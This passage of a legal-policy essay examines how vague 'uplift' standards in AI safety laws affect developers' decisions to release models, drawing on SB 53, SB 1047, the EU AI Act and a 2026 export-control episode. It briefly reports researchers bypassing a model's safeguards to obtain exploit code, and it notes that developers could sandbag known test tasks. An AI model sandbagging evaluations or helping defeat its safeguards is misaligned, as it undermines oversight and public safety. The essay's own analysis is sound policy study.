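Vague restrictions on speech can still fail legal challenges in Europe. In *Altuğ Taner Akçam v. Turkey* (2011), the Strasbourg court held that a law against "denigrating Turkishness" was too broad and vague for people to foresee its effects. Akçam, a historian who wrote about the Armenian genocide, had not been convicted, but the court let him bring the case because of the threat of prosecution. A researcher wanting to publish an open-weight model could cite this ruling. The Commission would reply that the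 Turkish law punished opinions, while Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce a physical danger. The case would probably depend on whether the required safeguards were proportionate.

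## Whether unclear uplift standards deter lawful model release

Even if courts uphold an uplift standard, a developer may keep a lawful model off the market for fear that a court will misjudge it. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it is one reason American courts are stricter about vague laws that restrict speech.

Suppose a lawful release is worth $20 million to its developer, whose lawyers estimate a 5% chance that a court would wrongly find it unlawful. If the only penalty is a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $50,000, and the company releases the model. Under the same legal wording, and therefore the same 5% risk, the company holds the model back if losing would cost $500 million, including the fine, a forced withdrawal and lost customers, because the expected cost is then $25 million. The break-even point is a loss of $400 million.

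By this arithmetic, California's SB 53 should deter very little. A developer certain to pay the maximum fine of $1 million would still make $19 million from a $20 million release. The EU AI Act could deter more. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, and a 5% chance of that fine has an expected cost of €30 million, which is more than a €20 million release is worth. But a company of that size earns far more from its main models. If its flagship is worth €2 billion, the same risk reduces that value by only 1.5%. Developers are most likely to withhold releases that earn them little, such as a research version or a free open-weight model.

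### More caution or less

Developers also choose how strong to make a model's safeguards. Craswell and Calfee (1986) analysed choices of this kind in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* and found that legal uncertainty can make firms either too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on the size of the penalty and how widely the likely rulings vary.

Suppose a model with no safeguards raises novices' success rate on a dangerous task by 30 percentage points. The company can reduce this gain as far as it likes, but each point of reduction costs $2 million, because stronger filters also refuse harmless requests and drive customers away. The law forbids "meaningful" uplift. Courts will probably draw the line at around 20 points, but nobody knows exactly where. The table gives the gain that would maximise the company's expected profit.

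| Loss if a court finds the company liable | Line equally likely anywhere from 15 to 25 points | Line equally likely anywhere from 0 to 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 30 points (no safeguards) | 30 points (no safeguards) |
| $50 million | 15 points | 30 points (no safeguards) |
| $500 million | 15 points | 0 points |

If the possible loss is $50 million, the company releases a more dangerous model under the vaguer law. When the line lies between 15 and 25 points, each point of uplift the company removes within that range reduces the chance of liability by ten percentage points. That is worth $5 million, more than the $2 million it costs, so the company removes it. When the line could be anywhere from 0 to 40, removing a point reduces the chance by only 2.5 percentage points, which is worth $1.25 million, so the company leaves it in. If the possible loss is $500 million, the same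 reduction is worth $12.5 million, and the company removes all the uplift. Greater vagueness therefore weakens deterrence when the penalty is moderate and strengthens it when the penalty is severe.

The two economists set out the mathematics in a working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), for the case where a liable firm pays for all the harm it causes. Let x be the riskiness of the firm's conduct, B(x) its benefit to the firm, L(x) the expected harm to others, and F(x) the chance that a court finds the firm liable. The firm's expected gain is:

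B(x) − F(x) × L(x)

At x*, the level of risk that is best for society, a slight increase in risk changes this gain at the rate:

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the chance of liability rise with risk. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm the firm expects not to pay for, which encourages it to take too much risk. The part after the minus sign is the increased chance of having to pay for all the harm, which encourages it to take too little.

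Calfee and Craswell show that firms can be too cautious even if courts err equally often in both directions. They also find that too little caution is most likely when the best level of risk is close to zero, because the expected harm is small and the firm gains little by avoiding liability for it. The best level of risk is presumably close to zero for weapons that could kill thousands. Where developers must pay for the harm their models cause, unclear wording may therefore make them careless more often than it deters them from lawful releases.

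The model assumes firms care only about average profits. Firms that dislike risk are more cautious, as the working paper's appendix shows. A start-up that would go bankrupt from a single judgment may withhold an AI model that a larger company would release.

### Why open-weight developers may be hit harder

If a regulator objects to an open-weight model, the developer cannot strengthen the filters on copies that other people have downloaded, or withdraw those copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from this loss of control.

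Uncertainty about liability matters most where penalties grow with time. Under the daily fines in the July FRONTIER bill, a company that withdrew a hosted model after 30 days would owe at most $30 million, so a 5% risk of liability would have an expected cost of $1.5 million. If a court held that a violation continues for as long as copies remain in circulation, an open-weight developer could owe $730 million after two years, and the same 5% risk would have an expected cost of $36.5 million.

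The developer also has to predict whether other people will remove the model's safeguards or train it further on dangerous material, and guess whether a court would still hold that the original model "materially contributed" to the harm. California's SB 53 excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute, so the answer depends on the same undefined phrase.

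Developers can reduce this uncertainty by testing. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that the company could not take the weights back after publishing them. Staff trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" threshold, and OpenAI released the model in August. Few small developers could afford such testing.

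Free models have a further disadvantage, because most of their value goes to users. If users gain $20 million from a model but the developer gains only $2 million, a 5% risk is enough to stop the release once the potential loss exceeds $40 million. If the developer gained the $20 million, that threshold would be $400 million. Society loses more than the developer does when a free model is withheld.

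Small developers also lack the lawyers to estimate the 5%, and a legal opinion may cost more than a free model earns. But most of them face little risk under existing American laws, because they fall well below the compute and revenue thresholds. The developers most at risk are those that publish their weights and are large enough for the laws to cover.

### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

Companies often complain about vague laws, but a complaint is weak evidence that a law has changed what they release. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain that greater uncertainty may change a firm's conduct only slightly but reduce its profits much more, because regulators are more likely to disapprove. The firm then has good reason to lobby for clearer rules, even stricter ones. In a 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they say this harm arises only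 when worse violations are more likely to attract enforcement, which is probably true of AI.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* drew many complaints, but it never became law, so its effect on model releases could not be measured. The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the law would have covered a modified version separately only if someone else had spent at least $10 million modifying the model. Below that amount, the original developer would have remained responsible.

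Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. Meta warned that it would discourage open-weight releases, and OpenAI wanted to leave the subject to the federal government. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that no developer could predict every use of its model. Her criticism was partly about vagueness but mostly about liability for what other people do, so a precise law that held developers responsible for every modified copy would have alarmed her just as much.

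Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, replied that the bill's spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that the bill required only "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in accident law. Developers already risked lawsuits for failing to take such care, so supporters could argue that the bill added little uncertainty.

In a late amendment in August 2024, the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a more familiar phrase. If unclear wording had been the main problem, the companies should have become less hostile. Anthropic did, telling the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it still found parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous", as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports. OpenAI and Meta remained as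 hostile as before. This is only rough evidence, because the same amendments also narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had happened.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not call "unreasonable risk" unclear. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it would miss small dangerous models and burden harmless uses of large ones. He wanted the law to consider where a model operates and what it does, which would require more judgment than a compute threshold. A year later he signed SB 53, which contains the phrase "materially contribute". The veto is therefore better evidence against numeric rules than against vague ones. The companies seem to have opposed the bill mainly because its duties were burdensome, especially responsibility for modified copies.

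### Meta and the European Code

Meta's refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice looks like a clearer case, because the company gave uncertainty as a reason. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objecting that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties" and goes far beyond the AI Act.

The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that OpenAI had already promised to sign the Code. The French company Mistral, which publishes open-weight models as Meta did, asked for a two-year delay to the Act but signed the Code anyway. Unclear wording cannot be the whole explanation for Meta's refusal if companies with similar products agreed to sign the same text.

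Uncertainty is also a weak explanation for Meta's refusal to sign the Code, because the AI Act still binds the company, which now has to defend its own method of compliance instead of relying on the Code. Kaplan's other objection, that the Code demanded too much, explains the decision better. Meta may also have had commercial reasons, since the Code has a separate chapter on copyright and authors were suing the company over its training data.

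Besides declining to sign a code, Meta has withheld a model. In July 2024 it announced that it would not release its next multimodal (image and text) Llama model in the EU, blaming the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". This is the best example I know of a developer holding back an open-weight model because of legal uncertainty.

However, the dispute was mainly about whether Meta could train on Europeans' personal data, which is unrelated to uplift. Meta also wanted European regulators to relent, so its public explanation may have been partly a bargaining position.

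### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards against use for hacking, and gave a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a few partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. After the government partly relented on June 26, the company restored Mythos to approved American organisations, and it restored Fable on July 1.

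Officials have disclosed little about their criteria. According to Freifeld's Reuters report, Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models. But he did not explain which military uses the models would make possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The regulation he cited covers military intelligence users from particular countries, whereas his order covered foreign nationals from anywhere.

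The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models and describes the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The company had already argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the reported bypasses gave "no Mythos-specific uplift".

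The dispute was about which baseline to use. The uplift from the bypass was close to zero compared with other public models, but it might have been considerable compared with no AI at all. The government published neither a baseline nor a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials doubted Anthropic's results or thought the comparison with other public models was irrelevant. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them against the same standard, and what guidance developers could rely on.

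The Commerce Department granted partial relief on June 26, after Lutnick decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for Mythos. He reserved the right to change his mind, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" (S&P Global, 2026).

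Politics may also have played a part. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since early 2026 over the military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that nobody can easily tell a safety decision from an attempt to hurt the company. Accounts of what happened before the release also differ. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its deployment, while an official told Axios that the administration had tried to persuade the company to wait.

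Anthropic withdrew its models because Lutnick's order named them and told the company what to stop doing, not because it was unsure what the law meant. The company had no standard from which it could have predicted the order. Words such as "meaningful" or "material" played no part in the episode, so it is weak evidence about their effects. It is much better evidence of how companies behave when the possible loss is enormous and the criteria are secret.

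Two weeks later, OpenAI dropped its plan for an open launch of GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners. The administration cleared a wider launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is likely, though OpenAI was responding to an explicit request and may have shared the government's concerns.

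Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company admits that the filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. It accepted this inconvenience to ordinary users to leave a wider margin below an unclear uplift threshold.

The uncertainty continued after the order. The administration finished a voluntary framework for releases in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns.

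### Releases since SB 53 took effect

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and no company appears to have publicly blamed its wording for cancelling or delaying a model. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's best public model was Claude Opus 4.5. By June 2026, it had released three more versions of Opus and then Fable 5, and OpenAI had gone from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6. Any concern about the law's phrase "expert-level assistance" did not stop these companies from releasing models every few months.

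The most prominent model that a developer chose to hold back was Anthropic's first Mythos model, which the company announced in April but did not release widely, citing the model's hacking abilities. Safety concerns explain this decision better than fear of SB 53, because the law does not ban releases and its fines are tiny compared with the value of such a model. Commercial caution may also have contributed, since a company blamed for a wave of cyberattacks would lose customers whatever the law said.

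This record fits the prediction that small fines deter little, but it is less reassuring about open-weight models, because nobody outside a company sees the models it decides not to publish. In July 2025, before SB 53 became law, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He cited safety, but Meta was also spending heavily on models that it might prefer to sell. A developer worried about liability would have behaved in much the same way.

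### Hesitation that legislators want

A legislature that passes an uplift standard presumably wants developers to hesitate before releasing some models, and *Boyce Motor Lines* suggests that American courts would accept this. A chilling effect is a problem only if it stops releases that would do more good than harm.

The release worth $20 million could be good or bad for society on balance. If the model has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $30 billion, the expected harm is $30 million, and society is better off without the release even if it is lawful. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $3 million, and holding the model back gives up an expected net benefit of $17 million. The lawyers' 5% estimate of legal risk does not help developers tell these cases apart. Hesitation is useful only if it makes developers more cautious about more dangerous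 models.

Vague duties can also be too easy on careless developers. Suppose a company could save $5 million by skipping its safety tests, at the risk of a $1 million fine under California's law. If the Attorney General has only an even chance of proving that a risk was "material", the expected fine falls to $0.5 million. A company that did the tests, meanwhile, has created the documents that a prosecutor would use against it, so the uncertainty burdens it more.

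If courts catch only one violator in four, economists traditionally recommend multiplying the penalty by four. Calfee and Craswell show that this works only if a firm pays just for the harm beyond what the law allows, so that a slight violation costs very little. If a firm that barely crosses the line must pay for all the harm it causes, the right multiplier is smaller and may be less than one, because fear of crossing the line already makes firms cautious. California's fines depend on the severity of the violation, which limits excessive caution near the line. A ban on release does not vary with severity, so even a model just over the threshold stays off the market.

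### What data would separate the explanations

Companies have reasons to blame unclear laws for decisions they made on other grounds, so their statements alone will not settle whether unclear standards deter lawful releases. But their behaviour can also be evidence, because different causes would lead them to act differently.

| Main reason for holding back a model | What should change the decision | Where else the same hesitation should appear |
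|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | Guidance that defines the term and leaves duties and penalties alone | Mostly models near the threshold |
| Burden of the duty | Cheaper testing or reporting under the same wording | Every covered model, including harmless ones |
| Commercial motive | A change in prices, costs or rivals' products | Countries with no AI law |
| Safety concern | New test results or better safeguards | Countries with no AI law, but only for dangerous models |

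The cleanest test would be possible if the European Commission published a definition of "significantly lowering the barriers" and changed nothing else. Researchers could then compare how much later developers release the same model in Europe than in the United States, before and after the definition was published. If the delay shrank mainly for models with borderline test results, the unclear wording had probably caused it. Researchers would have to exclude delays caused by data protection law, which seems to explain Meta's decision in 2024.

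Comparing penalties would also help show whether unclear wording deters releases. California and New York use nearly the same terms, but New York's fines for repeated violations are three times as high, and Europe's can be hundreds of times higher. If companies hesitate because of how much they could lose, they should hesitate more where fines are higher. Comparing the two states may reveal little, since most companies release a model in both at once and even New York's fines are small.

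The deterrent effect of unclear standards is hardest to observe in models that are never released. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including some they will never release. If California also asked companies, in confidence, why they had not released these models and what their lawyers and safety staff had advised, it could begin to count the lawful releases that unclear wording prevents.

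## What better drafting can and cannot repair

A legislature can keep a word such as "material" and still settle most of what the word leaves open. It can write some answers into the statute, have an agency supply others, and protect developers who judge carefully but turn out to be wrong. Each repairs a different defect, and most require money or time, or let some dangerous models through.

### Naming the user and the baseline

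The easiest repair is to state whose ability matters and what those people already have. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, did the first. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts, the order covered models that could substantially lower the barrier to making weapons "for non-experts". It also counted a model's dangerous abilities even if the developer had added safeguards, so developers knew to test with the filters off.

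A law that considers only non-experts would not cover a model that teaches a beginner nothing but shows an experienced virologist how to make a virus deadlier. The legislature can add experts as a second user group, but developers then have to run two sets of trials, and experienced virologists are hard to recruit.

Naming a search engine as the baseline would end most arguments about which comparison to use. But search engines now show AI-written answers above their links, so a laboratory that wants a comparison group without AI has to block more of the internet every year. A baseline fixed at a past date, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, doesn't change, but nobody can rebuild the internet of 2021 for a trial, so an agency would have to approximate it with a stored collection of documents.

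### Information that is already public

California's SB 53 and the July FRONTIER bill both exclude information that the public can get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion protects a developer whose model repeats an encyclopedia entry, and the developer can prove that it applies by producing the entry.

The FRONTIER bill's test of assistance also relied on availability. The plain-language summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), paraphrases that test as assistance "not otherwise publicly available". "Otherwise" suggests comparing the model with every other source, perhaps including rival models, but the word does not appear in the bill's own test.

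The hard case is a model that assembles scattered public facts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes an MIT classroom exercise on whether chatbots could help people without specialised training. Within an hour, the students had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and detailed protocols. Most of the facts were probably already in print somewhere, but the chatbots selected the relevant ones and put them in order.

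A court could apply the exclusion to each fact separately. The exclusion would then exempt nearly everything, because models learn most of the facts they supply from public text. Or the court could apply it to the whole answer. It would then exempt little beyond quotation, because a plan written for one user rarely matches anything published. The words "substantially similar form" favour the second reading, but a developer could not be sure of it. The exclusion also has a loophole. If someone posts a chatbot's plan on a website, the plan is now available from a source that is not a foundation model, and neither text makes clear whether the plan's origin matters.

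A better test would measure how hard the information is to gather. The law could treat a procedure as public only if someone in the named user group could find and assemble it with a search engine in 40 hours. A procedure would not count as public if novices who searched for a week found only 20 of its 40 steps and could not tell good advice from bad, even if 38 of the steps were online.

The comparison group in an uplift trial already shows what people can do with publicly available information. A statute that requires a trial and names a search engine as the baseline therefore hardly needs a separate exclusion for such information, except as a quick defence in easy cases.

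### Factors, good faith and safe harbours

A list of factors limits what officials may consider, which makes arbitrary enforcement harder. It gives developers little extra notice unless the legislature also ranks the factors by importance. If three factors point towards liability and three point away from it, the developer is no better informed than before. Ruling factors out may help more, for example by forbidding the agency to consider a developer's politics, its nationality or how much publicity the model has attracted.

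A scienter requirement makes punishment fairer, but it doesn't clarify the standard. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER bill excuse reasonable statements made in good faith, but not a developer's misjudgment of its own threshold. A legislature could extend the excuse to such misjudgments, but a company that barely tested its model could then honestly claim that it had seen no sign of danger. The excuse should therefore apply only to developers that tested adequately.

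A safe harbour does this more directly by protecting any developer that follows a recognised evaluation method, so the developer doesn't have to interpret a qualitative term. The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives gave similar protection to auditors, but not to the developers that hired them. A licensed verification organisation was immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it had committed wilful misconduct, and following the rules and official guidelines ruled that out.

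Evaluators still have no agreed test for dangerous capabilities, as Khan points out, and if an agency recognised a poor one, the safe harbour would protect dangerous models. The July bill addressed part of this problem by requiring the government to revoke an auditor's licence once technology had made the auditor's methods obsolete. A legislature could also have the safe harbour protect developers only from penalties, so that a developer that passed the test would owe no fine but would still have to add safeguards if the test proved to have missed something.

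### Rulings, reasons and guidance

Under a system of binding advance rulings, a developer describes its model and test results, and the agency decides before release whether the model violates the standard. This almost completely solves the notice problem for the company that asks. The US Justice Department has long offered opinions of this kind on foreign bribery. It answers within 30 days of receiving a complete request, and a favourable opinion creates a presumption that the planned conduct is legal. Companies have requested opinions only a few dozen times since 1980, partly because a request gives the government a detailed account of something that might be a crime.

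AI developers might be more willing to ask for a ruling, since they already publish much of their testing. But a ruling that takes six months may arrive after the developer has a newer model ready. An overworked agency also has reason to refuse doubtful cases, because the public will blame it for an attack but seldom for a useful model that was never released.

Publishing the reasons for a decision lets other developers learn from it. The July FRONTIER bill required the Secretary of Commerce to publish final emergency orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders or refusals to lift an order. If a company gave in during the 45 days of a provisional order, other developers might never learn what had worried the government.

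The same bill also gave the Secretary a reason not to publish methods. Before making a finding, the Secretary had to prepare a technical assessment that applied any methods the department had published. A Secretary who had published none could skip that step.

In another respect the bill would have made federal action much more predictable. The executive branch could have restricted a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency procedure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls against Anthropic on that ground in June, and under the bill he would have had to give a different reason. It is uncertain whether the revised bill keeps this limit. Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement on November 19 of a summary of the revised bill, with the full text to follow.

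Agency guidance can apply to every developer at once, and agencies can update it as models improve. California has very little of it. The technology department's yearly review covers only the definitions that determine who must comply, not "expert-level assistance". An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature removed even that power.

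Executive Order 14110 is a more useful model. It gave a broad definition in words, required the Commerce Department to write and update technical conditions, and set an interim compute threshold. The definition expressed the purpose, and the threshold gave companies a definite test from the first day.

The duty may begin before the guidance is ready. Khan warns of this gap in OpenAI's blueprint, under which Congress could displace state laws before a working federal system existed. The July FRONTIER bill gave the government 180 days to write rules for frameworks and gave developers a year to publish their frameworks, but the developers' deadline did not move if the government missed its own. Hashim and colleagues note that most measures in the SAFE AI draft would take effect only after 18 months. A legislature could avoid the gap by starting the duty a fixed time after the guidance appears,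 but an agency that opposed the law could then delay the duty indefinitely by withholding the guidance.

Updates can create a notice problem, as they did for the broadcasters in *FCC v. Fox*. The July bill handled this well for its compute and spending thresholds by making any change take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. Congress could apply the same rule to guidance on uplift, with an exception for emergencies.

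### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

SB 53 and the July FRONTIER bill require a developer to follow thresholds that it wrote itself and can revise, and few other duties would give it clearer notice. If the threshold is a number, a court can enforce it without hearing rival experts on what is reasonable. The order in *LabMD* was a problem because enforcing it would have required that testimony.

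The arrangement is much less effective at providing safety. Suppose three companies each have a model that raises novices' success rate on the same task from 15% to 24%.

| Company | Threshold in its framework | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Adds five percentage points | Must add safeguards |
| B | "Significantly helps" a novice | Open to argument |
| C | Triples the success rate | Need do nothing |

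Company A made the strictest and clearest promise, so it pays for safeguards that C avoids, and it is the easiest to fine if it breaks that promise. Its lawyers would sensibly advise it to copy B or C in the next edition. Only companies that word their thresholds clearly get the notice of what is required that makes self-set thresholds attractive.

Publicity pushes the other way, because researchers and journalists can compare frameworks and a company that weakens its own has to publish a justification. This would work better if companies also had to announce when a model crossed a line. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes amendments that required such announcements, along with a record of the developer's response. The September 2025 version instead required summaries of each risk assessment and its results, which gives the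 company more room in describing a model near the line.

Many advocates don't want AI companies to set the standards at all. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. They argued that the companies had broken the public's trust too often to write their own rules. But the government would face the same five gaps, with less knowledge of the models. Its standards would bind all three companies equally, which would fix the unfairness to A, but they would be no clearer than "significantly" unless officials defined them.

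The two approaches can be combined. ARI had earlier suggested that an agency could turn the best practices in companies' commitments into minimum standards. If most developers add safeguards at a gain of ten points, the agency could make that the most permissive threshold allowed. Company A could keep its stricter threshold, while B and C would have to change theirs. Developers would then share an interest in keeping their voluntary thresholds lax, so the agency could not keep adopting the industry's average indefinitely.

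### Criteria that are unsafe to publish

A law that describes dangerous uplift more exactly may also be more useful to attackers and to developers who want to evade it. Attackers can learn from a public list of test tasks which steps experts consider decisive. Developers can sandbag more easily because they know which tasks to train their models to fail.

The usual reply is to put the sensitive details in a confidential annex. The July FRONTIER bill allowed this for auditors' reports, provided the public version described what was missing and why. Developers could also redact their own publications, but had to send the government a full copy. SB 53 also requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, but they only have to keep the redacted information for five years, not send it to the state.

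These provisions keep evidence secret, which is fairly harmless. Keeping the criteria secret would be more serious, because a company cannot comply with a threshold it is not allowed to read. The agency could give the annex to each developer that the law covers, under a duty of secrecy. That would restore notice for those companies, but not for a start-up deciding whether to build a larger model, and outsiders could not check whether the agency treated rivals alike. Sharing the annex would also reveal the test to the companies that might game it.

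Much of the conflict disappears if the agency keeps only the tasks secret and publishes its other criteria and some practice tasks. A developer close to the threshold would still be unsure of its position, but the law could fairly spare it a fine if it had done well on the practice tasks.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below illustrates how several of these tools can be combined. It is not a recommendation. The figures are invented, and a legislature might reasonably choose others.

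> A developer must apply the required safeguards before it releases a model that gives serious uplift. A model gives serious uplift if it meets two conditions. First, with its filters off, it must help people who have a science degree but no experience of the relevant laboratory work to complete a task on the agency's list substantially more often than similar people who have a search engine and no foundation model. Second, that difference must make an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people appreciably more likely. The gain is the best estimate from a trial with at least 200 people in each group. A gain of 15 percentage points or more is substantial, and a gain below 5 is not. Between those figures, the agency must consider how much of a real attack the task represents. For the second condition, it must consider how well the developer's filters resist determined testers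 and whether the developer can withdraw the model. A developer that sends the agency the results of every trial 30 days before release owes no penalty for a gain below 15 points, unless the agency objected in writing before release.

Suppose a company wants to offer a model called Heron through its own website. In the company's trial, 30 of the 200 people with a search engine complete the task (15%), compared with 48 of the 200 with Heron (24%). The gain is nine percentage points.

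The clause settles much of how Heron's effect is to be measured. A state lawyer cannot compare Heron with no help at all, and the company cannot compare it with an older chatbot. Neither can bring in virologists, switch to ratios or choose an easier task. The company also knows that the best estimate counts. This matters because the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 17 points, which includes all three of the clause's outcomes. If Heron's true gain is nine points, a repeat of the trial would give an estimate below 5 about 15% of the time and an estimate of 15 or above about 6% of the time. Narrowing the interval to three points either way would take about 1,300 people in each group.

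The agency still has to decide whether nine points is substantial. The task might be one step of five, and officials could disagree about how much of an attack it represents. They also have to judge whether an attack has become appreciably more likely, which depends on who might try. If testers needed two days to get past Heron's filters and the company repaired the weakness within a week, officials could disagree about whether that is reassuring.

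So the clause still relies on the forecast that made uplift standards resemble the law in *Johnson*, but it limits the harm from that vagueness. The agency must establish the forecast after it establishes the measured gain, so the forecast can only narrow the set of models that need safeguards. The company also learns of any objection before release. If the agency doesn't object, the company owes no penalty, and if it does, the company can add the safeguards or contest the objection. For Heron, the procedure at the end of the clause does more to fix the notice problem than the definition does.

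Making the clause this precise narrows what it covers. Heron might greatly help an experienced scientist, or help novices with a task nobody thought to list, and the clause would cover neither case. It also wouldn't cover a model that raised success on a very hard task from almost nothing to 4%.

### Measuring ambiguity before a vote

Drafters usually judge by eye whether one wording is clearer than another. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a way to measure it. They give a group of raters a policy and a set of concrete cases, and ask of each case whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it. A rater who answers "permits" scores 1, one who answers "prohibits" scores 0, and one who thinks the policy does neither scores one half. If p is the average across raters, the disagreement on that case is:

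disagreement = 4 × p × (1 − p)

The policy's ambiguity is the average of its scores across all the cases. If 29 of 30 raters think the policy permits something and one thinks it prohibits it, the score for that case is about 0.13. If they split 20 to 10, it is 0.89. An even split gives the maximum score of 1. A case also scores 1 if all 30 raters answer one half, because none of them can tell what the policy requires.

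The formula can separate ambiguity that leaves individual readers unsure what a law requires from ambiguity that leads confident readers to disagree with one another. These correspond roughly to the two halves of the vagueness doctrine, because unsure readers lack fair notice, and disagreement among confident readers is a sign that enforcement may be arbitrary.

The researchers wrote 20 alternative university policies on speech about harm or violence, ranging from platitudes about a "welcoming environment" to a close copy of the legal test for incitement. They applied the policies to 20 real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, rated each policy. The researchers then used AI-simulated raters instead, whose ranking of the policies correlated moderately (0.48) with the human ranking. Asking a model directly how ambiguous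 each policy was matched the human ranking much less closely.

In a second test, they built policies that sounded vague but produced agreement, or sounded decisive but produced disagreement. Their measure ranked the ten policies that produced agreement as the least ambiguous, while direct AI ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. They had designed the test to expose this weakness in direct ratings, so it provides little evidence of how well their own method would work on examples designed to defeat it.

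In public consultations in Taiwan and Austria and a British experiment on group deliberation, more ambiguous statements did not win broader support. In the British data, ambiguity mainly turned strong agreement into mild agreement. These results weaken the political case for leaving "material" undefined, though legislators bargaining over a bill may behave differently from members of the public.

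A legislature could run such a test before voting. Each participant in the human study earned $6 for rating two policies, and the payments totaled about $1,800. A bill on uplift would need raters who know the subject, such as company lawyers, state attorneys and evaluation scientists. Hiring thirty of them for three hours at $400 an hour would cost $36,000, far less than one lawsuit. They could read descriptions of 20 invented models and apply California's wording, the FRONTIER bill's wording and the illustrative clause to each.

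The scores would have to come from people, at least at first, because Dong and colleagues have compared simulated raters with real ones only on campus speech, a very different subject from virology. The scores could show that one wording divides readers less than another on the same cases, but no particular score marks the point at which a law becomes void. They would also depend heavily on who picks the cases, since any clause looks clear if the invented models are all harmless or all obviously dangerous. To limit this influence, supporters and opponents of the bill could each write half the cases.

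Also, no one has checked whether a high score predicts real legal disputes. The nearest evidence that Dong and colleagues cite comes from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Hall and Paschal found in 2026 that, given one contract that later ended in dispute and one that didn't, AI-assigned clarity scores could be used to pick out the disputed one about three times in four.

Agreement is also not the same as good law. A clause under which no model ever gave serious uplift would get a perfect score.
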